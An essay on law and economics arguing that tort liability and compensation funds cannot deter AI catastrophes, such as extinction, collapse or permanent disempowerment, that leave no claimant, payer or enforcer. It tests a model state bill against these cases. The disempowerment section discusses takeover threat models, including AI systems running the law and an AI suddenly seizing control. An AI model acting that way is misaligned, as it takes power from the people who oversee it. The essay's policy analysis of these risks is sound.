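# Why compensation after the fact fails for irremediable AI catastrophes

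## How paying for harm after it happens is supposed to work

Liability law decides when someone who causes harm must pay for it. For accidents between strangers, most of it is tort law, a branch of private law that lets a victim sue the injurer and collect money, called damages, if the court finds the claim more likely than not to be true. Compensation funds and cleanup funds use public money, usually raised by a tax on an industry, to pay injured people or remove contamination. A payment owed only after harm has occurred is called *ex post*, while a charge for creating a risk, whether or not harm follows, is called *ex ante*.

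AI companies are already subject to tort law, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls it uncertain whether tort law suits them. This is partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Legal scholars have also begun to look for existing funds that an AI compensation scheme could copy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines vaccine injury programmes, nuclear liability and environmental regimes for features worth borrowing, such as pooled compensation. All these models come from fields where someone is left to pay and someone is left to receive the money, but the worst accidents that people fear from AI may leave no one to do either.

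### Repair and deterrence

A damages award repairs the victim's loss, as far as money can, and deters similar losses by giving anyone who might cause one a reason to be careful. Either effect can easily occur without the other, though people tend to treat them as one because a single payment usually achieves both.

Tort law does badly if judged only on how well it compensates victims. In 1881 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the system spends heavily on disputes and pays only those victims whose injurers turn out to be wrongdoers with money (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*). Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, cites estimates that administrative costs use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that, if there were no need for incentives, it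 would be best to drop liability and let ordinary insurance compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the victims' share of tort awards at roughly 50%, compared with an estimated 85% in the American vaccine injury programme.

New Zealand applied this reasoning fully to personal injury. A royal commission that began work in 1966 recommended round-the-clock state insurance for every injury, regardless of fault. In return, according to the national encyclopedia Te Ara, New Zealanders would give up the right to sue for damages. Parliament adopted the scheme with the support of both main parties. An injured pedestrian there receives compensation without having to prove anything about the driver, and the driver owes the pedestrian no compensation. The scheme compensates injured people but leaves deterrence to criminal law and safety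 rules.

The American vaccine injury compensation programme shows that collecting the money before the harm does not restore the deterrent. Congress created the programme in 1986, after lawsuits had threatened the supply of vaccines. According to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it, the money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. Because the tax depends on the number of diseases, a manufacturer that halved the injuries from that shot would still pay the same amount. The rates once followed risk more closely. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* describes an earlier formula that taxed vaccines with a pertussis component at $4.56. The flat tax is not a risk-priced charge, because it does not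 fall when the payer makes the activity safer.

Cleanup funds combine deterrence and repair. The best-known is Superfund, which the United States set up in 1980 for sites contaminated with hazardous waste. Its law makes past and present owners and operators of a site liable for the cleanup, along with those who produced the waste and some of those who carried it there. The fund pays where these parties "cannot be found or cannot pay", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025). Roughly speaking, the liability deters contamination and the fund repairs the damage. But courts have interpreted the liability as retroactive, so it also covers dumping that took place before the law existed, which it cannot have deterred. Congress reinstated the petroleum tax that helps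 fill the fund at 16.4 cents a barrel from January 2023 (EPA (2025)), and refiners pay the same rate regardless of how careful they are.

Deterrence without compensation is rarer in practice. Suppose injurers pay the state for the harm they cause, and victims bear their own losses. Shavell (2005) points out in a footnote to *Liability for Accidents* that this arrangement would lead both sides to behave in the way that is best for society, which no ordinary liability rule does when victims can also affect the risk. A corrective tax equal to the expected harm that an activity imposes on others also deters harm without compensating victims, and it applies before any accident happens.

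Some legal philosophers object to this division. On Richard Posner's economic view, victims receive damages only to induce them to sue. Ernest Weinrib and others reply that a tort case is about the wrong this defendant did to this plaintiff, and the remedy owed to that plaintiff in particular. They may well be right about the meaning of tort law, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not deny that liability also deters. For a disaster that no payment could put right, the deterrent effect matters most.

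### Why an injurer who pays for everything takes the right precautions

Liability law has two basic rules. Under strict liability, injurers must pay for any harm their accidents cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care, the standard set by the court. Negligence is the common rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

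The case for expecting either rule to deter rests on a short piece of algebra, which Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The expected harm is the probability times the size, *p(x)h*. Society bears the cost of the care and the expected harm together, so it does best when

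*x + p(x)h*

is as small as possible. Now look at the injurer under strict liability. The injurer pays for the care, *x*, and with probability *p(x)* also pays damages of *h*. The injurer's expected cost is therefore *x + p(x)h*, the same expression, and whatever level of care makes it smallest for society makes it smallest for the injurer too. The injurer goes on spending until one more dollar of care would cut expected damages by less than a dollar. Economists say that such an injurer has internalised the risk, meaning that whoever creates it bears a cost equal to the expected harm to others. Goodwill plays no part in the argument.

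A company whose activity has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss has an expected liability of $10 million. If a $3 million precaution would halve that chance, expected liability would fall to $5 million. The company would take the precaution because its total expected cost would drop from $10 million to $8 million. If the same precaution cost $6 million, the total would rise to $11 million and the company would refuse, which would also minimize the expected cost to society.

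Negligence leads to the same precaution. Suppose the court's standard of due care includes the $3 million measure. A company is then better off spending $3 million and owing nothing further than skipping the measure and facing $10 million in expected liability. But the court needs to know much more than under strict liability, where it only has to observe the harm. It must also work out what the right precautions were and what the company did.

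The rules also differ in who bears the remaining risk. Even with the precaution, there is a 0.5% chance of the accident, or $5 million in expected harm, and under negligence the victims bear it. Suppose the activity brings in $6 million before any spending on safety. Under strict liability, the company faces the full cost of $8 million and gives up the activity. Under negligence, it faces only the $3 million cost of the precaution and goes ahead, at a net loss to society of $2 million. Shavell calls this the problem of the activity level, which arises because courts judge how carefully someone acted but seldom ask whether the person should have done the activity at all, or done so much of it.

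The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current American law does not treat a decision not to build or deploy an AI system as a reasonable precaution that a plaintiff can say the developer should have taken. A developer could therefore take all the care the law requires and still leave everyone else to bear the remaining risk. Weil favours strict liability largely for this reason.

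The algebra also assumes that the injurer knows *p(x)*, or can find it out and wants to. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, doubts that AI developers will want to. Society relies on frontier developers to discover the dangers of their own systems, and the threat of liability may discourage them from investigating and disclosing what they find. If so, liability could make precautions less well informed even where it makes them more profitable. This objection seems serious, but it concerns how well liability works when the injurer does pay. With the largest catastrophes, the first problem is whether the injurer will pay at all.

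### What the result depends on

In the example the company buys its precaution because of a bill that it expects and will most likely never receive. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says the same of AI developers: the expectation of liability shapes their decisions, and the awards themselves matter only through it. Whatever has to be true for the bill to arrive must therefore hold in the future that the company foresees on the day it makes its choice. There are four conditions:

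- someone survives to make the claim;
- the payer has enough money;
- the damage is of a kind that money can repair;
- a court or agency is able to enforce payment.

The first three conditions are the usual list. The fourth, an institution that can make the company pay, is implicit in that list, because without one even a living claimant with a good case against a rich company collects nothing. Nobody needs to mention this when discussing ordinary accidents, and Shavell (1984) takes a working court for granted in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. The paper's main grounds for choosing between liability and regulation include the chance that injurers could not pay in full and the chance that they would never face suit. Weil states the condition explicitly, noting that a catastrophe could make an award unenforceable by bankrupting the company or by disrupting society so badly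 that the legal system no longer functions.

Repair needs all four conditions. Deterrence can work without the third, at least in principle. No award brings back someone who died in an accident, but the prospect of paying a large one may still make a company careful, provided the sum reflects the loss. Deterrence can even work without a victim who sues, if the state collects instead, but it still needs a payer who has the money and someone able to take it.

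Courts can often correct for partial failures of liability by raising damages. If injurers escape liability half the time because nobody can trace the harm to them, a court can double the damages in the cases it does see, so that the expected payment again equals the harm. In general, as Shavell shows, if the harm is *h* and the chance of being held liable is *q*, damages of *h/q* restore the incentive. In nearly half of the oil spills that the federal government responds to, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. But when *q* is zero, no multiple of the damages is large enough. Multiplying damages also doesn't help against an injurer who is already judgment-proof, meaning one who lacks the assets to pay in full.

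The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico is about as large an accident as the system has handled with all four conditions in place. BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion (in 2018 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The federal oil spill fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and may now spend at most $1.5 billion on any one incident, so it could not have covered that amount. A comparable spill with different responsible parties could have had a different outcome, according to the same report.

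### The catastrophes and the claim

An irremediable catastrophe is one from which humanity can never fully recover. It can take three forms. In extinction, every human dies, so no one is left to claim compensation. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose for good the power to decide their future or enforce their claims, so no one has to compensate them. In civilizational collapse, the institutions and industries that large societies depend on break down so badly that the survivors never fully rebuild them. A collapse would probably also destroy the courts and whoever was supposed to pay.

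If a company knows this, it expects its liability for such an event to be zero or close to it, however large the harm. When *h* is zero, the injurer's sum is just *x*, the cost of care, which is smallest when the company spends nothing. The company may have other reasons to avoid the catastrophe, but the threat of damages doesn't give it another.

This reasoning suggests a strong thesis, that only charges the risk-maker pays fully in advance can deter an irremediable catastrophe. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* comes close to it. Weil argues there that, since no one can hold AI companies responsible after an uninsurable catastrophe, the only way to make them bear the risk is to hold them responsible for the expected harm beforehand. The thesis needs testing, especially the words "only" and "fully in advance". Weil's remedy is to add punitive damages, a sum beyond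 the victims' actual losses, when a system causes a smaller accident of a kind connected with the larger risk. Under that rule, a company pays before the catastrophe but after some harm, and a company that never has the smaller accident never pays. If such a rule can deter a catastrophe, the thesis is false in its strong form.

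## Checking who survives, who can pay and who can enforce

To test a liability rule or a compensation fund for AI, imagine that the catastrophe has already happened and look for a claimant, a payer with enough money, and a court or agency able to enforce payment. (Whether money could repair the loss is a separate question.)

Among irremediable catastrophes, only extinction is certain to leave no survivors, no one who can pay and no one who can enforce payment. The table compares extinction, permanent disempowerment and civilizational collapse with a recoverable disaster, in which an AI system kills a million people but the country's institutions keep working.

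| Catastrophe | Is there a claimant? | Is there a payer? | Is there an enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, institutions intact | Yes: the injured and the families of the dead | Only in part: the damages exceed what any company or insurer has | Yes, if the company has assets within the court's reach |
| Civilizational collapse | Yes: the survivors | Probably not: firms, insurers and the currency may have failed | Probably not: courts and police may have stopped working |
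| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, but the law may give them no claim | Possibly, and a very rich one | No |
| Extinction | No | No | No |

A reform that closes one gap may leave another open. Compulsory insurance would provide some money after a million deaths, when the company responsible cannot pay. It would not help disempowered people, who may face a company that has plenty of money but that no court can force to pay.

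### A million deaths

Gabriel Weil calls a harm *practically non-compensable* if it is so large or disruptive that nobody could bring a claim for it or collect the damages. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil includes extinction and any harm that stops the legal system from working. Weil also includes harms that are too expensive to compensate, such as an AI system killing a million people.

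American regulators put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million. That figure is the amount of money people accept for taking small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. At that rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Courts tend to award somewhat less than regulators would, as Weil notes in the AXRP interview, but even half of $10 trillion is far more than anyone could collect.

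Insurance would cover very little of the loss. Weil puts the largest policies at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that some companies hold several large policies at once, but that their total cover never exceeds $20 billion. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers under strain could bear a loss in the low tens of billions, and almost nothing beyond that. Trout puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Spending all of it would cover about a tenth of the loss.

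In practice, insurers might pay nothing. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those are some of the main ways an AI system might kill a great many people.

That leaves the developer's own wealth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That would cover about 13,000 deaths at $10 million each. But the company had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so in a bankruptcy the victims would probably have to share the cash with its suppliers. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026) and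 that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

The largest technology companies could pay more. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Trout thinks it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion judgment would exhaust any of them. But $300 billion would cover only 3% of $10 trillion in damages. Their market values run into the trillions, but these are a poor guide to what victims could collect, because shares in a company that had just killed a million people would presumably be worth very little. Smaller developers own even less that a court could seize. Their assets are mostly software, reputation and skilled staff, and in California, where many of them work, staff are free to leave for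 a competitor.

An article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed what the company at fault can pay. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers must cover the claims of an insurer that fails. If the AI industry could raise $2 trillion this way, it could pay for 200,000 of the million deaths, which is a large improvement but still leaves most of them uncovered.

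Governments would probably also provide relief. Trout describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster. Public money would help the victims, but the company would have no reason to fear a payout it doesn't have to fund.

### Extinction

A right to damages for human extinction is worthless, because nobody would be left to claim, pay or enforce them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes a similar point about gambling in a footnote to *Existential Risks* (2002). He writes that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect whether the bet won or lost.

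Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Illustrative figures from Weil's AXRP interview show how this could be true. Suppose a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths. The second amounts to 8,000, since about eight billion people are alive. Extinction therefore accounts for nearly 99% of the expected deaths, despite being a hundred times less likely. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if the first risk stayed the same, extinction would remain the larger one unless its probability fell below about one in 80 million.

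The figure of 8,000 expected deaths also excludes everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom observes that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm, by a factor that depends on whether and how much we discount benefits in the distant future. Liability law can't include these people, because someone who never exists suffers no injury and has no relatives to sue on their behalf. Smaller disasters have the same gap, since families can claim for the dead but nobody can claim for the children the dead would have had. The omission is a modest error in those cases, but in an extinction it could be most of the loss.

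Bostrom argues more broadly against relying on a response after the event. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, so his argument also covers permanent disempowerment and unrecoverable collapse. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents through trial and error, because these happened many times and left people alive to change their habits and institutions. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to correct the first error, so a policy of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work. Society has to anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it.

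Liability law relies on trial and error more than it may seem to. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a plaintiff claiming negligence has to show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Precautions mostly become well established because earlier accidents showed they were needed. Insurers likewise base their prices largely on past claims. Strict liability depends less on earlier accidents because the court only has to observe the harm, but no court could do that after extinction.

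Bostrom qualifies the argument in another footnote. People have seen milder versions of a few existential risks, such as asteroid impacts, which helps them estimate the chance of a large one. He thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent. If AI causes smaller accidents first, courts would still exist and could learn from them.

### Collapse

A collapse leaves claimants, possibly hundreds of millions. Bostrom considers a nuclear war that some people survive but civilization does not, leaving the survivors in stone-age conditions. They have suffered a terrible wrong and can name the wrongdoer, but they have no working court to hear their claims.

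To collect damages, survivors would need more than a court. They would need records to prove who caused the harm, a defendant who still owns something of value, and an award in money that someone will accept. An AI company's data centres are worth little without electricity or customers. Even a compensation fund that had collected its money years earlier might not be able to pay them, because funds hold bank deposits and government bonds, and the banks and governments that owe that money would have collapsed too.

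Partial collapses are easier to deal with. If one country fell apart and others did not, its citizens might sue the company abroad, wherever it still had assets. It could help to have international agreements under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments, as Weil recommends. After a collapse that is irremediable for humanity as a whole, people would have few places left to sue from.

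### Permanent disempowerment

People who have permanently lost the power to enforce their claims cannot force anyone to compensate them, even though the payer may be richer than any company today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such disempowerment could happen without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, less obviously, because these systems need human work. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy's output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that did not, and wages would no longer be the main way that money reached households. Governments would come to depend on taxing AI profits instead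 of workers. The paper compares them to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Automated police and armies would then remove the last check, which is that soldiers can refuse orders and populations can revolt.

People in such a world might live comfortably for a long time. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy grows and people live on state payments or income from shares, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In either version, a company, or a group of AI systems that in effect own themselves, could have many times the money needed to compensate people for their losses.

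Compensation could fail even if the courts stayed open. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could come to draft laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases, until people could no longer follow the law without AI help. Weil's examples of practically non-compensable harm include a legal system that has broken down, but the category should probably also cover one that runs smoothly and no longer serves the people who need to use it.

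If the process is gradual, people will have years in which they could still sue, but it is hard to see what they would sue for. Disempowered people could therefore lose the enforcer before they ever had a claim. A company that replaces its accountants with software has done nothing that tort law forbids, and the harm comes from millions of such decisions. Weil accepts that liability deals badly with structural harms and long chains of causation. His example is AI systems interfering in elections, where no individual could bring a tort claim. Trout also thinks that, without significant changes in the law, developers are unlikely to be liable for harms that emerge from many AI systems interacting, because nobody could show which system was the cause.

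People disagree about how likely the gradual route is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including this one, points out that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A serious interruption, such as a political backlash, might leave the courts in charge of the companies. But the table does not depend on the gradual route. If an AI system took control suddenly and spared the population, people would be equally unable to enforce a judgment against whoever held the wealth.

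### Applying the test to a model bill

Some of the liability bills proposed by American legislators cover harms that can be compensated after the fact. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A hacked company usually survives, can add up most of its losses and has a court to go to. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would help claimants who can already bring a case in a working court.

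The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is more ambitious. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for American states. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Harm counts as catastrophic if it meets any one of four thresholds:

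- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deaths and injuries may come from one event or add up over 12 months.

The bill provides well for claimants. Anyone who suffers such harm could sue, alone or in a class action, and so could the state's attorney general. A developer could not use its contracts to force victims into arbitration. The limits on enforcement are mostly those of any state law. Weil warns that courts may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country, and sovereign immunity generally protects governments from such suits.

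Its provisions on payers are more mixed. Liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the responsible developers, which must then recover the others' shares. This helps if a small company has modified a rich company's model. But it covers only developers in the chain that produced the model, so a company that built the model alone is the only payer. Passive investors and independent businesses that merely use or host the model owe nothing. The proposal in Lawfare would reach much further, because competitors that had nothing to do with the model would have to contribute.

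The Future of Life Institute bill does not require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or keep money in reserve. This omission is odd because the institute's two-page summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of failures on a scale that no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. If that is right, compensation depends on what the developer owns on the day of the judgment.

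At $10 million a death, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, the same as the threshold for property damage. Insurance might cover harms up to $10 billion or $20 billion, if the developer had bought it and no exclusion applied. A developer with Anthropic's cash could in principle pay about $130 billion, and the richest developers perhaps a few hundred billion. On these rough figures, the bill could secure full compensation for harms from $1 billion to some tens of billions, and for harms around ten times as large when the defendant is among the wealthiest. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, and the victims would collect a few percent of their damages.

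The bill has almost no effect for irremediable catastrophes. Extinction would meet its threshold of 100 deaths, but nobody would be alive to file a claim. When a commenter suggested to Weil that joint and several liability would solve the problem, Weil replied that it does little good if no one is alive to sue or be sued, or if the legal system no longer functions. After a collapse, survivors would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, and the bill has no provision for pausing that period while the courts are closed. Gradual disempowerment might never meet any of the thresholds, since people can lose their influence without injuries, property damage or power outages.

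One clause lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction (an order to do something or to stop), but it is unclear what the attorney general could ask a court to stop before catastrophic harm occurs. The section that creates the liability makes developers pay for such harm once it occurs, but does not forbid them to do anything.

According to the institute's summary, strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release. That seems right for a disaster that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people, but the word "catastrophic" in the bill's title does not cover the catastrophes that people fear most from AI.

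### The case for more compensation schemes

Tran argues that research on AI governance has focused too much on preventing harm and too little on what happens afterwards. Tran reasons that AI systems change as developers retrain them and people use them in new settings, so no advance list of risks will be complete, and nobody can estimate the probability of some risks. Some harms will therefore get past any preventive measures, and the victims will need a way to obtain compensation. Many of them will live in a different country from the developer, so national liability law may not help them.

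This is a good argument for any harm that society survives. Tran sorts the harms using a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly, who classifies risks by how complex they are and how quickly people must respond. A chatbot that gives a customer false information causes a simple, short-term harm, and private insurers have begun to sell cover for it. A nuclear accident is relatively simple too, but its effects last for decades. Financial crises are complex and need a response within days, while environmental damage is complex and slow. Private insurance works best for the simple harms, and the others need more help from governments or international bodies.

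The scheme leaves out whether society recovers. A worldwide financial crash and a permanent seizure of power by an AI system might both count as complex and fast, yet a fund could help after the crash and not after the seizure. Tran says that catastrophic AI harms would exceed the capacity of any single state. The remedy Tran considers is for states to pool their capacity, which makes sense if the harm overwhelms one state and leaves others still functioning.

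COVID-19 vaccine compensation programmes set up through the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the Covax vaccine alliance paid people injured by vaccines without asking them to prove fault. As Tran explains, they operated even in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts or no real insurance market. An international body supplied the payer and enforcer that claimants there lacked locally. A similar fund could compensate people for an AI disaster in a country whose government had failed, but only because the institution and its money would be elsewhere. If a catastrophe reached every country, there would be no unaffected place to keep such a fund.

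Existing international schemes are also too small to compensate for a catastrophe. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability requires at least €700 million of cover from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from its member states together. At $10 million a death, that total of €1.5 billion would compensate for fewer than 200 deaths. An AI fund could be larger, but Tran doubts that governments should fully underwrite one. Companies build AI mainly for profit, and a public guarantee could let them keep the gains while taxpayers covered the losses.

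## Checking whether money could repair the loss

Suppose the victims of an AI catastrophe survive and the company pays all the damages a court orders. Whether the money repairs the harm still depends on what the victims lost.

### Replaceable and irreplaceable losses

Economists who study damages call a good replaceable if its owner believes an equivalent is for sale. *Tort Damages* (Arlen 1998), a survey of the field, gives cars and clothing as examples. The right award for a wrecked car is its market price, because the owner can use the money to buy another. A good is irreplaceable if its owner knows of no equivalent on the market. Health is the usual example, since someone who loses a leg cannot buy an equivalent one, however large the award.

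In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends as before, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing* compensation gives them something else to enjoy, meant to leave them equally well off overall. Goodin's example is a bereaved person who receives a free Mediterranean cruise.

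Goodin thinks it matters whether compensation replaces people's means or displaces their ends, because ends-displacing compensation forces them to give up what they were doing with their lives and take up something else. Many economists would see no difference as long as the person ends up equally satisfied. Goodin compares ends-displacing compensation to selling someone's house without permission and then pointing out that the price was excellent. Governments also seem to prefer replacing means. Of 18 kinds of financial support for ill or injured people in Britain in the late 1970s, only four or five paid anything for pain or lost abilities.

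After a recoverable disaster, money can replace much of what was lost, including homes, factories and wages. But Goodin points out that paying victims the market price helps them mainly because there is a market where they can buy a replacement. If a civilizational collapse destroyed the markets, even an ordinary house could become irreplaceable.

Permanent disempowerment is a harder case, because the victims may have plenty to spend money on. Means-replacing compensation for lost self-government would have to give people another way to govern themselves, and then they would no longer be disempowered. That leaves ends-displacing compensation, such as a comfortable income. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people already have such an income, so more money would add to it without restoring any of the self-government they lost.

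Some people might accept that trade, since many have little political influence now and don't seem to miss it. Others would refuse at any price. Goodin reports that when a British commission on a third London airport asked residents how much money would compensate them for moving away, 8% said no amount would. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail for residents of small island states who lose their homeland, and that the ends-displacing kind can add to the harm. Losing self-government permanently seems at least as hard to compensate for.

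### What wrongful-death damages pay for

When an accident kills someone, the family can usually sue for wrongful death. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) points out that all of the damages go to the victim's dependents and heirs. The award mainly replaces the victim's lost future earnings, and it may include a sum for what the victim suffered before dying. In one set of American cases that Arlen cites, the average award for that suffering was $83,700 and the median was $28,500, in 1987 dollars.

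These damages leave out most of what the victim lost. Someone killed at 30 may lose 50 years of life, but the award is based mainly on the income from those years. If the victim supported nobody, the relatives may have lost very little money. Courts could award more, but the relatives would receive that money too.

For this reason, economists sometimes say that full compensation for a death would have to be infinite. Arlen reports a reply by the economist David Friedman, who argues that money fails to compensate the dead because they cannot use it, and that this would be true even if life had finite value. If people were paid before anyone was hurt, while they could still enjoy the money, a finite and perhaps quite small sum would be enough.

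### Why a small risk has a price

People already accept money for small risks of death when they take dangerous jobs. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a safer one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. For every 10,000 workers who take it, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and one more worker is expected to die. The value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million, which is the total price of 10,000 small risks and not an amount for which anyone has sold their life.

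Estimates vary widely. One study that Arlen cites found an average of $6.4 million, but about $1 million or less for workers in high-risk jobs and $10 million or more for some in very safe ones. Part of the gap may arise because people who need money badly, or who mind danger less, take the dangerous jobs. American agencies still use the same value for every American, even though rich people will pay more to avoid a risk, as the philosopher John Broome notes in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024).

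The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, since updated). At that rate, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, compared with $10 trillion at the rounder figure of $10 million per life.

If a company's activity exposes each of a city's 100,000 residents to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, one resident is expected to die. At the official value, the risk to each person is worth $142, so paying everyone in advance would take $14.2 million. Each resident who accepts the $142 has a 99.999% chance of living to spend it. If the company instead paid the $14.2 million after the death, the person who died could not spend any of it.

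The price of a risk does not simply grow in proportion to the risk. Let *u(w)* measure how good someone's life is with wealth *w*, on a scale where death counts as zero, and suppose the person has no heirs to provide for. If *p* is the probability of death, the smallest payment *c* that the person would accept satisfies

*(1 − p) × u(w + c) = u(w)*.

The left side is the chance of survival multiplied by how good life would be with the extra money. The right side is how good life is without the risk or the payment. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, the money only has to make life about 0.001% better. When *p* is one half, it has to make life twice as good, and when *p* is 99%, a hundred times as good. If no amount of money could make this person's life more than twice as good, no payment would be enough for any risk above one half. When death is certain, no payment is enough for anyone, because the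 left side is zero whatever the amount.

This is why someone can reasonably accept $142 to take a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying but refuse $14.2 million for certain death. It is also a reason to be careful about multiplying the value of a statistical life by the world's population.

Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser that shows the same gap for a nonfatal injury. A woman would spend $5,000 on treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies that avoiding the loss of a breast is worth $100,000 to her. But she might sensibly insure only her medical bills, because a $100,000 payout would not restore the breast. When a loss is irreplaceable, the amount worth spending on prevention can be much larger than the payout worth insuring for.

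### Whether ignorance should make a death cheaper

Broome (1978) argues in *Trying to Value a Life* that putting a price on the risk of death is illegitimate. Economists often justify a government project by showing that the people who gain could pay the people who lose, so that nobody ends up worse off. No payment can achieve this if the project kills someone. The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid the problem by asking what people would accept for the risk before anyone knew who would die. Broome replies that the victims accept so little only because they don't know they are the ones who will die.

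In one of his examples, a computer has put the names of the people a project will kill in a sealed box. If officials opened the box, those people would refuse any sum and the project would fail the test. While the box stays shut, everyone accepts a modest payment and the project passes, although the same people will die. In another example, one project will kill one known person and a second will kill a thousand unknown people. Mishan's method favours the second project because the known victim of the first would refuse any sum.

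Broome also supposes that people ignore a chance of death as small as one in ten million. A government could then kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and count the cost as zero. In each case the government knows that someone will die and that no amount of money could compensate that person, so Broome thinks it is taking unfair advantage of people's ignorance.

Regulators can avoid these strange results by giving every expected death the same value, whether or not anyone knows the victim's name. At $14.2 million each, the thousand deaths cost $14.2 billion and the single death costs $14.2 million, so regulators would favour the project that kills one person. A one-in-ten-million risk costs $1.42 per person. Across 50 million people that is $71 million, or $14.2 million for each of the five expected deaths. But regulators who do this can no longer claim that compensation leaves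 everyone unharmed. They can use the figure to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and it still comes from choices that people made without knowing whether they would die.

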